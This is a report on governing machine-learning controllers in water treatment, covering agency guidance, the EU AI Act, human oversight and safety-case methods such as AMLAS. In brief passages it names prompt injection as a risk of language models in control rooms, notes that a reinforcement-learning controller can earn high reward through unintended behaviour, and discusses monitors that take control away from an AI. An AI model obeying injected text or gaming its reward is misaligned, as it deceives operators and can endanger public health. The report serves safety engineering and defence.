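IEC 62443 and AWWA's guidance help a utility keep intruders away from a learned controller but give little help in deciding how much control to give it. Two official texts address that decision more directly. On 3 December 2025, CISA, two other US agencies and agencies from six other countries published voluntary guidance on AI in OT. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will impose binding duties on some AI used in supplying water.

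### The agencies' four principles

Under the guidance's four principles, owners should understand AI and its risks, consider whether it suits the OT job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The most useful advice for a small utility comes under the second principle, where CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend checking whether an established tool already meets the need before buying a more complex one. For example, a plant with steady groundwater may gain almost nothing from using machine learning to set its chlorine dose, because ordinary feedback control already keeps chlorine at the setpoint.

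The agencies illustrate such an assessment with a fictional organisation that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. It hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and it requires false alarms to be rare. The only risk the agencies list is that staff might replace equipment too early. The example omits the risk that the model misses a failure and gives no numerical limit for false alarms. A utility adapting it for a dosing model would need to include both.

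### Testing, fallback and records

The agencies want owners to test AI away from the working plant first. Testing starts on simple setups that can be changed quickly, moves to more realistic equipment, including physical hardware connected to the test system, and then continues at the plant. Virtual controllers can speed up testing where physical effects don't matter. A virtual PLC is enough to check that the software rejects a dose above its limit, but finding out whether a permitted dose clears muddy water takes jar tests or a pilot plant.

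Data should flow out of the OT network without giving the AI persistent access to the network. This arrangement suits monitoring better than dosing, for the reasons given in the cloud-hosted example.

Under the guidance, owners should also set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system, and plan how staff will bypass or replace the AI. The guidance suggests no thresholds, and they are hard to choose. If a model that sets the coagulant dose hands over control only when settled water becomes too cloudy, the plant will already have treated several hours of water with the wrong dose. A threshold on the raw water, such as a turbidity higher than any in the training data, would return control immediately, but in the conditions where a simple formula or an unpractised operator is most likely to struggle.

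The agencies advise logging an AI's decisions under an identity separate from that of any ordinary user or machine. The Oldsmar incident is a good reason to do this, since no published record establishes who changed the setpoint. The agencies also tell owners to ask suppliers whether a product can run without a continuous internet connection, and to require suppliers to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

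Two other suggestions in the guidance need more caution than it gives them. The first is that software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection as a plant's processes mature. The SWaT results showed that such detectors can fail when normal operation changes, so a utility that used one instead of a fixed chlorine limit could be replacing a good safeguard with a poor one. The second is to update models continuously with new plant data. This can correct drift, but TR 5469 rules out learning during operation for any component that can affect a safety function.

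The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are mostly written for IT. The three documents they recommend, all from the European standards body ETSI, cover AI security, so they would not help a utility judge whether a chemical dose is right. For general risk management, the agencies refer utilities to the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is also voluntary and covers every industry.

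### Language models and agents in the control room

CISA and ASD's ACSC write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their main reason is that a language model can produce a false but plausible statement, and an operator who acts on it could damage equipment or make the process unsafe. The agencies also note that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers, and that the models' reasoning is hard to audit. Another risk is prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains instructions that change its behaviour.

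Some of these reasons may weaken with time. Developers can remove much of the randomness, and better models make fewer false statements. But a utility would still have to show how often a model fails in rare plant conditions, and the failure-free running times worked out for IEC 61508 are just as long for a language model as for any other model. The potential benefit is also small, because a trip that compares the chlorine level with a fixed limit doesn't need to process language.

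The guidance is less clear about uses that do not involve making a safety decision, which are most of those proposed. Suppose a language model summarises the night's alarms for the morning shift and omits a brief turbidity alarm on one filter. The operator may then run that filter at full rate, even though the model made no safety decision. Showing the complete alarm list beside the summary would help if staff still read the list.

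AI agents take actions themselves, which leaves less opportunity for that kind of check. The agencies suggest error-checking to keep an agent's outputs within expected bounds. Like a supervisor on a pump controller, this error-checking catches only the errors that somebody thought to set a bound for.

### How well people can oversee a model

The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, meaning that a person takes part in the decision. They write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." The protection this gives depends on what that person can realistically do.

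Time is the first constraint on human oversight. When a valve movement causes a pressure wave within seconds, an operator cannot intervene in time. Chemical dosing is slower, but a model that recalculates the dose every one to five minutes, as K-water's does, produces 288 to 1,440 doses a day. An operator who had to approve every one would soon approve them without checking.

The guidance offers a more practical arrangement, in which the system brings in a person when it crosses a safety threshold, when another sensor gives a conflicting reading or when the plant changes state. A PLC could accept small changes in dose automatically and send large ones to an operator. But if the PLC accepts any change of up to 5% from the previous dose, a model that raises the dose by 4% every five minutes can double it in an hour and a half without an operator's approval. Measuring each change from the last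 dose a person approved prevents this.

Operators have to divide their attention among all the alarms they receive. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one about every two and a half seconds. Industry guidance commonly aims for no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, or roughly 1,000 a week. The ten false alarms a week in the earlier SWaT example would add only about 1% to that load, but they do more damage because staff learn to ignore the detector. The number of alarms becomes a problem in a storm, when a dozen learned models that use the same river readings may all raise alarms at once.

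Over-reliance is harder to see because it develops while the system is working well. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested for it in a 1993 experiment. Volunteers flew a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and watched an automated system that was supposed to correct engine faults. They noticed only about a third of the faults the automation missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the automation caught nearly all of its failures. The volunteers were students, not experienced plant operators, but the conditions that produced the worst results (steady automation and other work to do) resemble those at a small waterworks at night.

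Operators also lose skill when automation works well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the easy work and leaves people with the hardest cases and less practice at handling them. If a dosing model hands over to staff on ten difficult days a year, and five shift teams share those days, each team doses by hand only about twice a year, always in bad conditions. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, including separate instruments and their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is invalid. This training helps staff notice a bad dose, but they still need practice to choose a better one.

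Operators often make mistakes too. An employee may have mistyped the setpoint at Oldsmar, and in the pump-scheduling tests described earlier, operators' recorded schedules broke tank limits far more often than the learned policies did in simulation. A model also doesn't get tired during a night shift.

Having an operator review a model's recommendations can increase the number of errors. Suppose a model recommends 10,000 doses, of which ten are bad, and the operator catches eight of those. If the operator also replaces one good dose in a thousand with a bad one, that adds about ten errors, and the plant ends up with 12 bad doses instead of ten. Whether this makes the plant less safe depends on how serious the errors are, since the eight that the operator caught might include the only one that would have made people ill.

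The reply is a strong argument against treating human approval as proof of safety, but a much weaker one for removing people, because operators can use information the model doesn't have, such as a jar test, the smell of the water or a phone call from a farm upstream. Their oversight is most useful when they have such information and time to use it, and a utility can measure both in drills. Engineers who analyse protection layers commonly assume that a trained operator with a clear alarm and enough time will still fail about once in ten demands, which makes an operator a useful safeguard but far too unreliable to be the only one.

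### What the EU counts as a safety component

The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the management and operation of certain critical infrastructure, including water supply.

The first concerns what the system does. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amends the definition of a safety component to mean one that either fulfils a safety function or endangers people's health and safety, or property, if it fails. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, determines that purpose. According to the regulation's introduction, systems intended solely for purposes such as optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience do not fulfil a safety function.

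The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the definition more narrowly. An infrastructure system would meet it only by performing one of six listed functions, such as detecting dangerous situations, limiting harm or supervising another safety system. For most of the six, the system would also have to directly protect the "physical integrity" of the infrastructure. The second half of the definition, which covers systems whose failure endangers people, would then have little effect, because those systems would still need to perform a listed function.

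The phrase "physical integrity" also fits a burst main better than unsafe water. Water without chlorine can make a whole town ill without damaging any pipe or pump. The Commission probably did not mean to exclude that kind of harm, because one of its two examples of high-risk systems for water is a system that predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water. The other is an AI pressure sensor, and neither example involves chemical dosing.

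The second condition for a system to be high-risk under this heading is that the utility using it is a critical entity, meaning its government has identified it as critical under a separate EU directive. The same chlorine controller could therefore be high-risk in a capital city but fall outside this part of the Act in a village. Governments can keep their lists of critical entities confidential, so a supplier may not know which of its customers are on them. The Commission suggests that suppliers can meet the high-risk requirements anyway and that utilities can ask for compliance in their contracts.

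The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and they state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

### An alarm, a pump scheduler and a chlorine controller

The table applies the amended definition and the draft guidelines to three systems, assuming the utility is a critical entity. The classifications are inferences because the Commission has not ruled on any of these cases.

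| System | Probably high-risk if | Probably not high-risk if |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly alarm | Staff depend on it to detect unsafe water | It adds a warning to conventional alarms that already cover the hazard |
| Pump scheduler | Its stated purpose includes maintaining pressure or a reserve for fires | It only cuts electricity costs, and separate cut-outs protect the tank levels |
| Chlorine controller | It sets the dose and nothing independent stops badly disinfected water | Independent equipment stops water with too little chlorine as well as too much |

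The anomaly alarm is hard to classify because the Commission's examples treat similar detectors in electricity grids differently. A detector that supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability is high-risk. One that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not, because it is only one of several precautions and a person decides what to do. The difference is apparently whether the plant could operate safely without the detector. A plant can come to depend on a detector for safe operation without any change to the software, for example if staff stop taking hand samples because the alarm has always been right. A detector used only for intrusions falls outside the high-risk category in any case, because the Act treats cybersecurity separately.

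The Commission's road examples treat software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not software that only analyses traffic. By analogy, the draft's exclusion for optimisation software is harder to apply to a pump scheduler that controls the pumps directly than to one that only advises, because a loss of pressure can contaminate the supply.

The chlorine controller has the strongest case for being classified as high-risk. Disinfection prevents disease, so a controller that stops dosing endangers people. The definition covers components whose failure is dangerous as well as those with a safety function, so a supplier couldn't rule the controller out just by arguing that it is automation for saving chemicals and has no safety function. The European Commission also advises considering whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A high-chlorine trip would protect against an overdose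 but not an underdose, so on its own it shouldn't take the controller out of the high-risk category.

### Duties and dates

Most of the duties fall on the provider. It must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use relevant and sufficiently representative training data, document the design, build in automatic logs and supply instructions. The system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. It must also be designed so that people can oversee, override and stop it, and can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The utility must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A utility that develops its own model for its own plant takes on the provider's duties too.

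The requirement for representative data could make a real difference to dosing. A supplier that had trained a model on one dry year would struggle to show that its data represented a river that floods. But a company selling a chlorine controller would be the first to judge its own compliance, because among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body.

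These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems that follow the EU's harmonised standards are legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. AI safety components built into machinery follow a separate route, and equivalent requirements are due to apply to them by 2 August 2028.

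According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament and Council explain that once a supplier has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting these duties, provided the design stays unchanged. A supplier that first sold a dosing product in November 2027 could therefore still sell it to new plants in 2029.

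How this rule applies to learned models is unclear. A supplier usually refits a dosing model for each river and could argue that only the parameters change, while the design stays the same. An inspector could reply that those parameters determine the dose. The rule also gives suppliers a reason to delay a major redesign, even one that would make the product safer, because a redesign would end the exemption.

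### Comparing the guidance with the Act

The guidance applies to critical infrastructure owners of any size that use AI in OT, and it covers pump schedulers and other optimisation tools that the Act mostly leaves out. It also addresses practical matters that the Act barely covers, such as testing with real controllers and returning to conventional automation. The Act requires that somebody can stop a high-risk system, and the agencies also want the owner to know what will run the plant afterwards. But a utility can ignore the guidance without penalty, while breaching the Act's high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

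The Act can make suppliers produce evidence, whereas the guidance could only encourage a company like K-water to tell its customers about its safeguards. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk dosing system would have to document its design, state its accuracy in the instructions and keep records that an authority could inspect. Much of this evidence would not be public, so an independent researcher might learn no more than before.

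Neither text sets a maximum dosing error, a false-alarm rate or a minimum trial length. Even if an EU utility that is a critical entity complied with the Act and followed every recommendation in the guidance, its engineers would still have to decide how large an error in the chlorine dose is safe for customers.

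## What a safety case for a learned dosing controller would require

In a safety case, the engineers would state how large a dosing error they accept and give evidence that the plant can cope with it. Standards and regulations already require safety cases in several industries, including nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control.

### Claims, context and evidence

Engineers begin with one claim about the system and divide it into smaller claims until a test result, calculation or record can support each one directly. They also state the context in which the claims apply and the assumptions behind them. Many industries draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has a separate symbol for each of these parts. A case for a chlorine controller at the plant described earlier might contain this fragment (the limits are illustrative):

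- Claim: the controller does not cause unsafe chlorine levels in the water that leaves the works.
- Context: this river, this plant, one named version of the model, and water no colder than 5°C. "Unsafe" means below 0.5 mg/L or above 4 mg/L at the outlet of the contact tank.
- Assumption: the plant's hazard analysis has found every way in which the controller can affect chlorine.
- Argument: the controller normally chooses a safe dose, and separate equipment stops the water when it doesn't.
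- Sub-claim 1: in the stated conditions, the controller's doses keep chlorine within the limits. Evidence: tests on storm and ordinary records by people who did not build the model.
- Sub-claim 2: if chlorine passes either limit, a trip with its own analyser closes the outlet in time. Evidence: timed tests of the trip, and the analyser's calibration records.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a safety argument is valid only while the context it assumes remains true. Here, chlorine held at 0.5 mg/L for 30 minutes gives 15 mg·min/L of disinfection. Chlorine works more slowly in cold water, so that may be too little if the river falls to 2°C. The safety case would then no longer apply to the plant, even though every test in it was sound.

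Writing down the argument also exposes gaps in the evidence. An engineer who tests the trip with a simulated signal can confirm that the valve closes in time, but not that the analyser would read a real overdose correctly. Specialists call such a gap an assurance deficit. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) cites several studies that propose reusable arguments for finding and reducing these deficits.

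### The six stages of AMLAS

The best-known method for building such a case around a learned model comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. Each stage produces evidence and has an outline argument, called a pattern, that engineers complete with details of their own system. Paterson and colleagues' 2025 version illustrates the stages with a model that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

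In Stage 1, engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and decide which safety requirements the learned part must meet. The stop-sign model has to find any sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. These figures depend on the car's speed and brakes and on how many frames the rest of the software needs. Hawkins and colleagues note that a conventional backup can reduce what engineers have to prove about the learned part. If the backup is a person, engineers also have to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

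In Stage 2, engineers translate those requirements into terms they can measure on a model. They need at least one requirement for performance and one for robustness, meaning performance holds as conditions vary. The stop-sign model must score at least 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, and damaged or partly hidden signs.

Stage 3 concerns data, which should be relevant to the place of use, accurate, balanced between different kinds of case, and complete enough to cover the ranges from Stage 2. Completeness quickly becomes difficult, since the six features in the stop-sign example have 1,728 possible combinations. Engineers divide the data into three sets, for development, the developers' own tests, and verification.

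Developers train candidate models in Stage 4, log the reasons for their choices and select the best candidate using their own test set. Stage 5, verification, tests the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen, which should include a larger share of hard cases than usual. For the stop-sign model, the verifiers increase the fog until the model fails, then compare that level with the worst fog they expect on the road. They can sometimes prove mathematically that small changes in the input won't change the output, but such proofs are not yet practical for many of the large networks used in industry.

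In Stage 6, deployment, engineers check that the model still works on its final hardware, record their assumptions about its surroundings and monitor it in use. The car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's numbers less precisely, so engineers have to rerun the verification tests there. A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the full AMLAS process to automatic emergency braking for pedestrians and reports that it yields 34 pieces of evidence. But AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the safety requirements it starts from are correct. If a plant's hazard analysis overlooked algal blooms, engineers could complete all six stages without considering them.

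### SACE and methods for reinforcement learning

York's companion method, Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE), is meant to produce those requirements. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an iterative method with eight stages, which cover the operating context, hazardous scenarios, a safe way of operating, safety requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification. At a waterworks, SACE would cover the instruments, PLCs, pumps and operators together, and AMLAS would cover the dosing model.

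In *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*, Lloyd's Register Foundation, which funded the work, calls SACE the first detailed process for creating a safety case for an autonomous system. There is little evidence from practice. *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* reports that a team which chose SACE for a very large uncrewed submarine struggled to find examples of its use on real projects.

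York researchers have since proposed a broader argument for the safety of a whole AI system, in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) propose combining several extensions to conventional assurance, but expect these to go only "some way" towards closing the gap with conventional safety-critical systems.

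The most relevant successor to AMLAS for pumps and chemical dosing is AMLAS-RL, which adapts the six AMLAS stages to reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the three datasets of Stage 3 with plans for training, internal testing and verification, because a reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting. The four data properties then apply largely to the simulator, which must, for example, reproduce the real dynamics accurately and cover the full range of operation. The developers must not see the verification plan while they build the system.

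The verifiers have to measure each hazard directly rather than treat a high reward as evidence of safety, because a controller can earn a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. In Stage 6, engineers log sequences of actions as well as single outputs, since a series of individually reasonable actions can lead to a bad outcome.

Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle on no more than 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time, averaged 15.9 steps in unsafe zones and collided 7.6% of the time. The verifiers then ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the researchers advised returning to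 Stage 3.

Independent tests on hard cases helped here, but the evidence for the original pass was weak. The limit of 20 steps applied to each mission, and many missions could have exceeded it even though the average was 15.9. A safety case for dosing would have the same flaw if it compared average chlorine with a limit meant for every hour. The success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials also has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it doesn't establish that the true rate is above 60%.

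There seems to be no widely known safety case for a learned controller at a waterworks or chemical plant. One of the closest published cases in engineering terms is for a car's chassis control. Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues at Porsche and the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS developed it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*. They chose a type of model that people can interpret, which made the case easier to support.

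The AI Clinician is closer in function to a dosing controller, because it uses reinforcement learning to recommend doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that the hardest part of applying AMLAS to it was defining unsafe treatment, which required clinicians, developers and safety engineers to work together. A safety case for dosing would need plant operators instead of clinicians. It would also need stronger evidence if the controller injected the dose itself, since the AI Clinician only advises.

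### The stages applied to K-water's coagulant controller

K-water has published more about its coagulant models than about its chlorine model. The coagulant models learn from past records, so the original AMLAS stages fit them. The last column of the table lists evidence missing from the public record, though K-water probably holds some of it.

| Stage | Evidence required | Public | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
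| 1. Scope | Hazards, plant description, and the requirements that fall to the model | Four inputs, ten types of water, automatic injection | Hazard analysis; how much safety depends on the model |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits on error, and the conditions in which they apply | A target of 0.5 NTU for settled water | Largest acceptable dosing error; range of water covered |
| 3. Data | Relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness | One to three years of records, with spikes removed | Number of storms and blooms; checks for fouled analysers |
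| 4. Training | Log of choices; developers' test results | Reasons for choosing the inputs; close match to past doses | Rejected models; errors on the hardest days |
| 5. Verification | Separate team's results on unseen, difficult cases | An evaluation with outside experts in 2024 | The results of that evaluation |
| 6. Deployment | Tests at the plant, recorded assumptions, monitoring and fallback | A 16-month pilot at Hwaseong; correction by feedback | Dose limits, overrides, response to analyser failure, rules for retraining |

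The largest gap is in Stage 2. Nobody can judge whether K-water's accuracy score of 0.98 is high enough to be safe without knowing how large an error the plant can tolerate in a storm.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, helps show what Stage 6 would need. It concerns nuclear sites, but many of the problems it covers also arise in water treatment. It describes three kinds of monitor. One checks that the inputs stay within the conditions the model was designed for, one checks for signs of uncertainty inside the model, and one checks that the outputs stay within safe bounds.

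An input check can easily catch turbidity higher than in any training record. It is harder to catch an unfamiliar combination of individually familiar readings, such as high turbidity in unusually cold water. Software can search for such combinations, but the consultancy Adelard advises against relying heavily on it, and against treating a model's own confidence score as the probability that the model is right. Output limits are more dependable, but Adelard observes that a random number generator could also produce outputs within a safe range, so limits alone are not enough to justify using the model.

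Adelard suggests giving rare but dangerous cases more weight in the training data than they have in normal operation. K-water could do this with storms, but the extra weight would not add information that the records lack. The 72 hourly readings from a three-day storm describe only one storm. The extra weight could also make the model less accurate on ordinary days.

Evidence on sensor failure should be easier to produce for K-water's formulas than for a large neural network. Engineers can calculate how much the dose changes if, for instance, the pH probe reads 0.3 too high. They would also have to check whether the false reading makes the system classify the water as a different type, because it would then use a different formula and the dose could jump.

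Security needs its own argument, and the car industry's standard ISO/SAE 21434 already requires one, called a security assurance case. However, *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) found a notable lack in the published research of methods for checking the quality of these cases.

Adelard says that handover to a human supervisor is an effective safeguard only if the supervisor can recognise the need to intervene and reach a safe state in time. K-water would therefore have to establish whether operators at Hwaseong step in during a crisis, since accounts conflict. If the safety case relied on those operators, K-water would also have to show that they can take over in a storm. Adelard also warns that organisations can use the supervisor as a "liability sink" who takes the blame for failures that were hard to detect.

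### Model drift, retraining and change control

A safety case that is sound when the controller starts work can become unsound as the river, the plant or the model changes. Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the running model's performance against its safety requirements, and the plant switches away from the model if it falls short. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that make those requirements out of date. For example, when hospitals began using an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, its developers discovered hazards that their original analysis had missed and had to reconsider that analysis. A new factory upstream or a different coagulant could also require a waterworks to reconsider its hazard analysis.

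Feedback can hide drift from online monitoring. If K-water's predicted dose gradually becomes too low, the feedback correction may make up the difference on ordinary days and keep settled water at its turbidity target. The error would matter in the next storm, when the feedback arrives hours late. Staff who recorded only turbidity could miss the problem, but recording the correction as well would show it growing over time.

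Retraining can fix drift but weakens the existing evidence. Adelard expects almost any change to the data or training process to require complete revalidation, because nobody can predict how it will alter the model's behaviour elsewhere. Even a different order of training records can produce a noticeably different model.

This is too strict for an ordinary linear regression, which gives the same formula regardless of the order of the records. Engineers can also compare the old and new formulas across the whole range of inputs. Sorting the water into new types is riskier because it can change the dose for water that isn't in the new records.

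Once dosing is automatic, most of the doses in the new records come from the old model. If the retrained model matches those doses closely, that mainly shows that it resembles the old one. K-water would need evidence that the recorded doses were right, such as the quality of the settled water or jar tests done at the time.

Change control means that nobody alters the system without recording the change, assessing its effects and approving it. Adelard would apply it to the training data, the algorithm, the training process and the finished model. Changes to other equipment matter too, because a new type of turbidity analyser may give slightly different readings from the one that produced the training data. If each of K-water's 43 plants uses ten coagulant models, retraining every model once a year would produce more than one new model a day to assess and approve.

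Automation can reduce the effort of reassessing safety after a change. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, describes work that links software pipelines to certification, so that a change detected in operation triggers updated evidence and a new safety evaluation. Someone still has to decide whether the new evidence supports the old claim. A model that learns continuously leaves no time for that decision, and Adelard considers such models infeasible to justify unless the system can tolerate anything they might learn to do.

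### Two routes to assurance

A utility can treat the learned part of the controller as untrusted and rely on independent protection for safety, or it can claim that the learned part is itself reliable enough. Both arguments rest on assumptions that specific facts could disprove.

| Route | Premise | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent protection | It detects every dangerous result | The trip responds to high chlorine but not low chlorine |
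| Independent protection | It acts in time | Unsafe water has already passed the outlet |
| Independent protection | It doesn't fail together with the controller | Both use one analyser, or an intruder can alter both |
| Independent protection | The safe state lasts long enough | Storage runs out before staff can restart treatment |
| Reliable model | Its requirements cover every dangerous error | The hazard analysis missed a kind of water |
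| Reliable model | The tests represent future conditions | The river changes, or the test records contain few storms |
| Reliable model | Staff would notice its failures | An underdose leaves no visible sign |
| Reliable model | The evidence applies to the version in use | Someone has retrained the model |

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue for independent protection wherever possible. They point out that most reasons for using AI have nothing to do with safety, so a plant can often gain the benefits without making the AI safety-critical. In their preferred design, the plant keeps its existing safety function and controller, and a monitor decides in every control cycle whether the AI or the old controller runs the process. If the AI behaves badly, the old controller usually takes over before the safety function has to act. An AI failure then reduces production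 but does not endanger anyone.

In plants with no separate safety function, the monitor and the old controller have to keep the process safe. The safety case must then show that the monitor hands over control before the process becomes unsafe, that the old controller can recover from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the old controller. Winther and Fredriksen consider this arrangement workable if the process changes slowly enough to allow the switch.

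Coagulation changes slowly, and the monitor in their design watches the state of the process rather than the AI's output, so it detects a bad dose late. If a low dose takes three hours to show up as cloudy settled water, a plant treating 500 cubic metres an hour will have underdosed 1,500 cubic metres by then. The old controller can correct the dose only for later water. The plant would also need to divert water when turbidity after the filters rises, or check each dose before injection. Checking doses requires a second estimate of the right dose and limits the AI's possible benefit, because the check will also reject any unusual dose that is better than the conventional one.

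Winther and Fredriksen leave human factors out of their analysis. This is a serious omission at a waterworks, because someone has to restart the plant after each trip and may be tempted to disable a trip that keeps interrupting the supply.

The case for claiming reliability is strongest when independent protection is unavailable or would be too slow. Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently achieve the same demonstrated reliability as conventional software, "for all but the simplest applications". IEC 61508's targets support this conclusion because they imply decades of failure-free operation. But a regression with four inputs may be simple enough to fall under Adelard's exception. Winther and Fredriksen likewise accept that engineers can assure some kinds of AI if they know enough about its inner workings. They object that this condition rules out the most capable models,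 but a utility whose simple formula already doses well has little need for those models.

Adelard also allows a third claim, that the AI prevents more harm than it causes. UK nuclear operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so a model with some dangerous failures could be acceptable if the alternative were worse. K-water might argue that its system reacts to a change in the river within minutes, whereas staff used to take more than half an hour. To support that argument, K-water would have to compare the model with its operators in the same storms.

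For chlorine, independent protection is the better way to prevent large errors. Protection against small errors that persist within the limits depends on the model's accuracy and regular laboratory tests, so a complete case would need some evidence about the model even at a plant with excellent trips.

### Criticisms of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. Leveson would have them look for ways the system could be unsafe.

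The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. A utility that has run a dosing model for several years without a known accident could easily make the same assumption.

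One reply is to include counter-arguments, which safety engineers call defeaters, in the case. For the chlorine fragment, a defeater might be that the trip's analyser fouls at the same rate as the controller's. The team must then produce evidence against it, change the design or record it as a remaining doubt. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad et al., 2024) explores using a language model to write defeaters. That might lengthen the list, but people who know the plant would still have to judge which ones matter.

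Independent review is the other main reply. UK nuclear policy requires a separate assessment of computer-based safety systems as well as evidence of good development. High Value Manufacturing Catapult's *Trustworthy AI adoption* (2026) argues that industrial AI needs third-party testing in realistic conditions, though the organisation has an interest because it helps provide such testing.

Review does not guarantee that a safety case is sound. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which failed to challenge it properly. *ACCESS* (2024) describes reviewing the evidence behind a case as often informal, manual and prone to error. The AMLAS-RL paper contains a slip that a reviewer should catch. As printed, its formal requirements confuse the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so one of them requires a collision on at least 60% of missions.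 The reported results suggest that the researchers checked the intended requirements rather than the printed ones.

Critics also complain about paperwork. Thirty-four pieces of evidence may be manageable for a national corporation, but the town of Braham has only two public works employees. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod safety case had become a paper exercise, yet he recommended making safety cases shorter and clearer rather than abolishing them. Reusable argument patterns can also save effort, and a supplier could prepare the parts common to all its customers. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous, so each plant would still need its own evidence about its river, instruments and staff.

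The hardest criticism of safety cases to answer is that there is little evidence they make systems safer. The UK began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations after the *Piper Alpha* platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The same reforms moved offshore safety to a different regulator, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the cases. AMLAS has also had little testing. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that their paper relies on an illustrative example, and they list basic open questions, including how to define precise safety measures for a model and how to keep the evidence valid throughout the model's life.

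Supporters of safety cases can reply that the usual alternative is to check a system against detailed rules, and nobody has written those rules for learned dosing. A safety case at least requires the supplier to state its assumptions so that others can challenge them, but this only helps if someone outside the supplier can read it.
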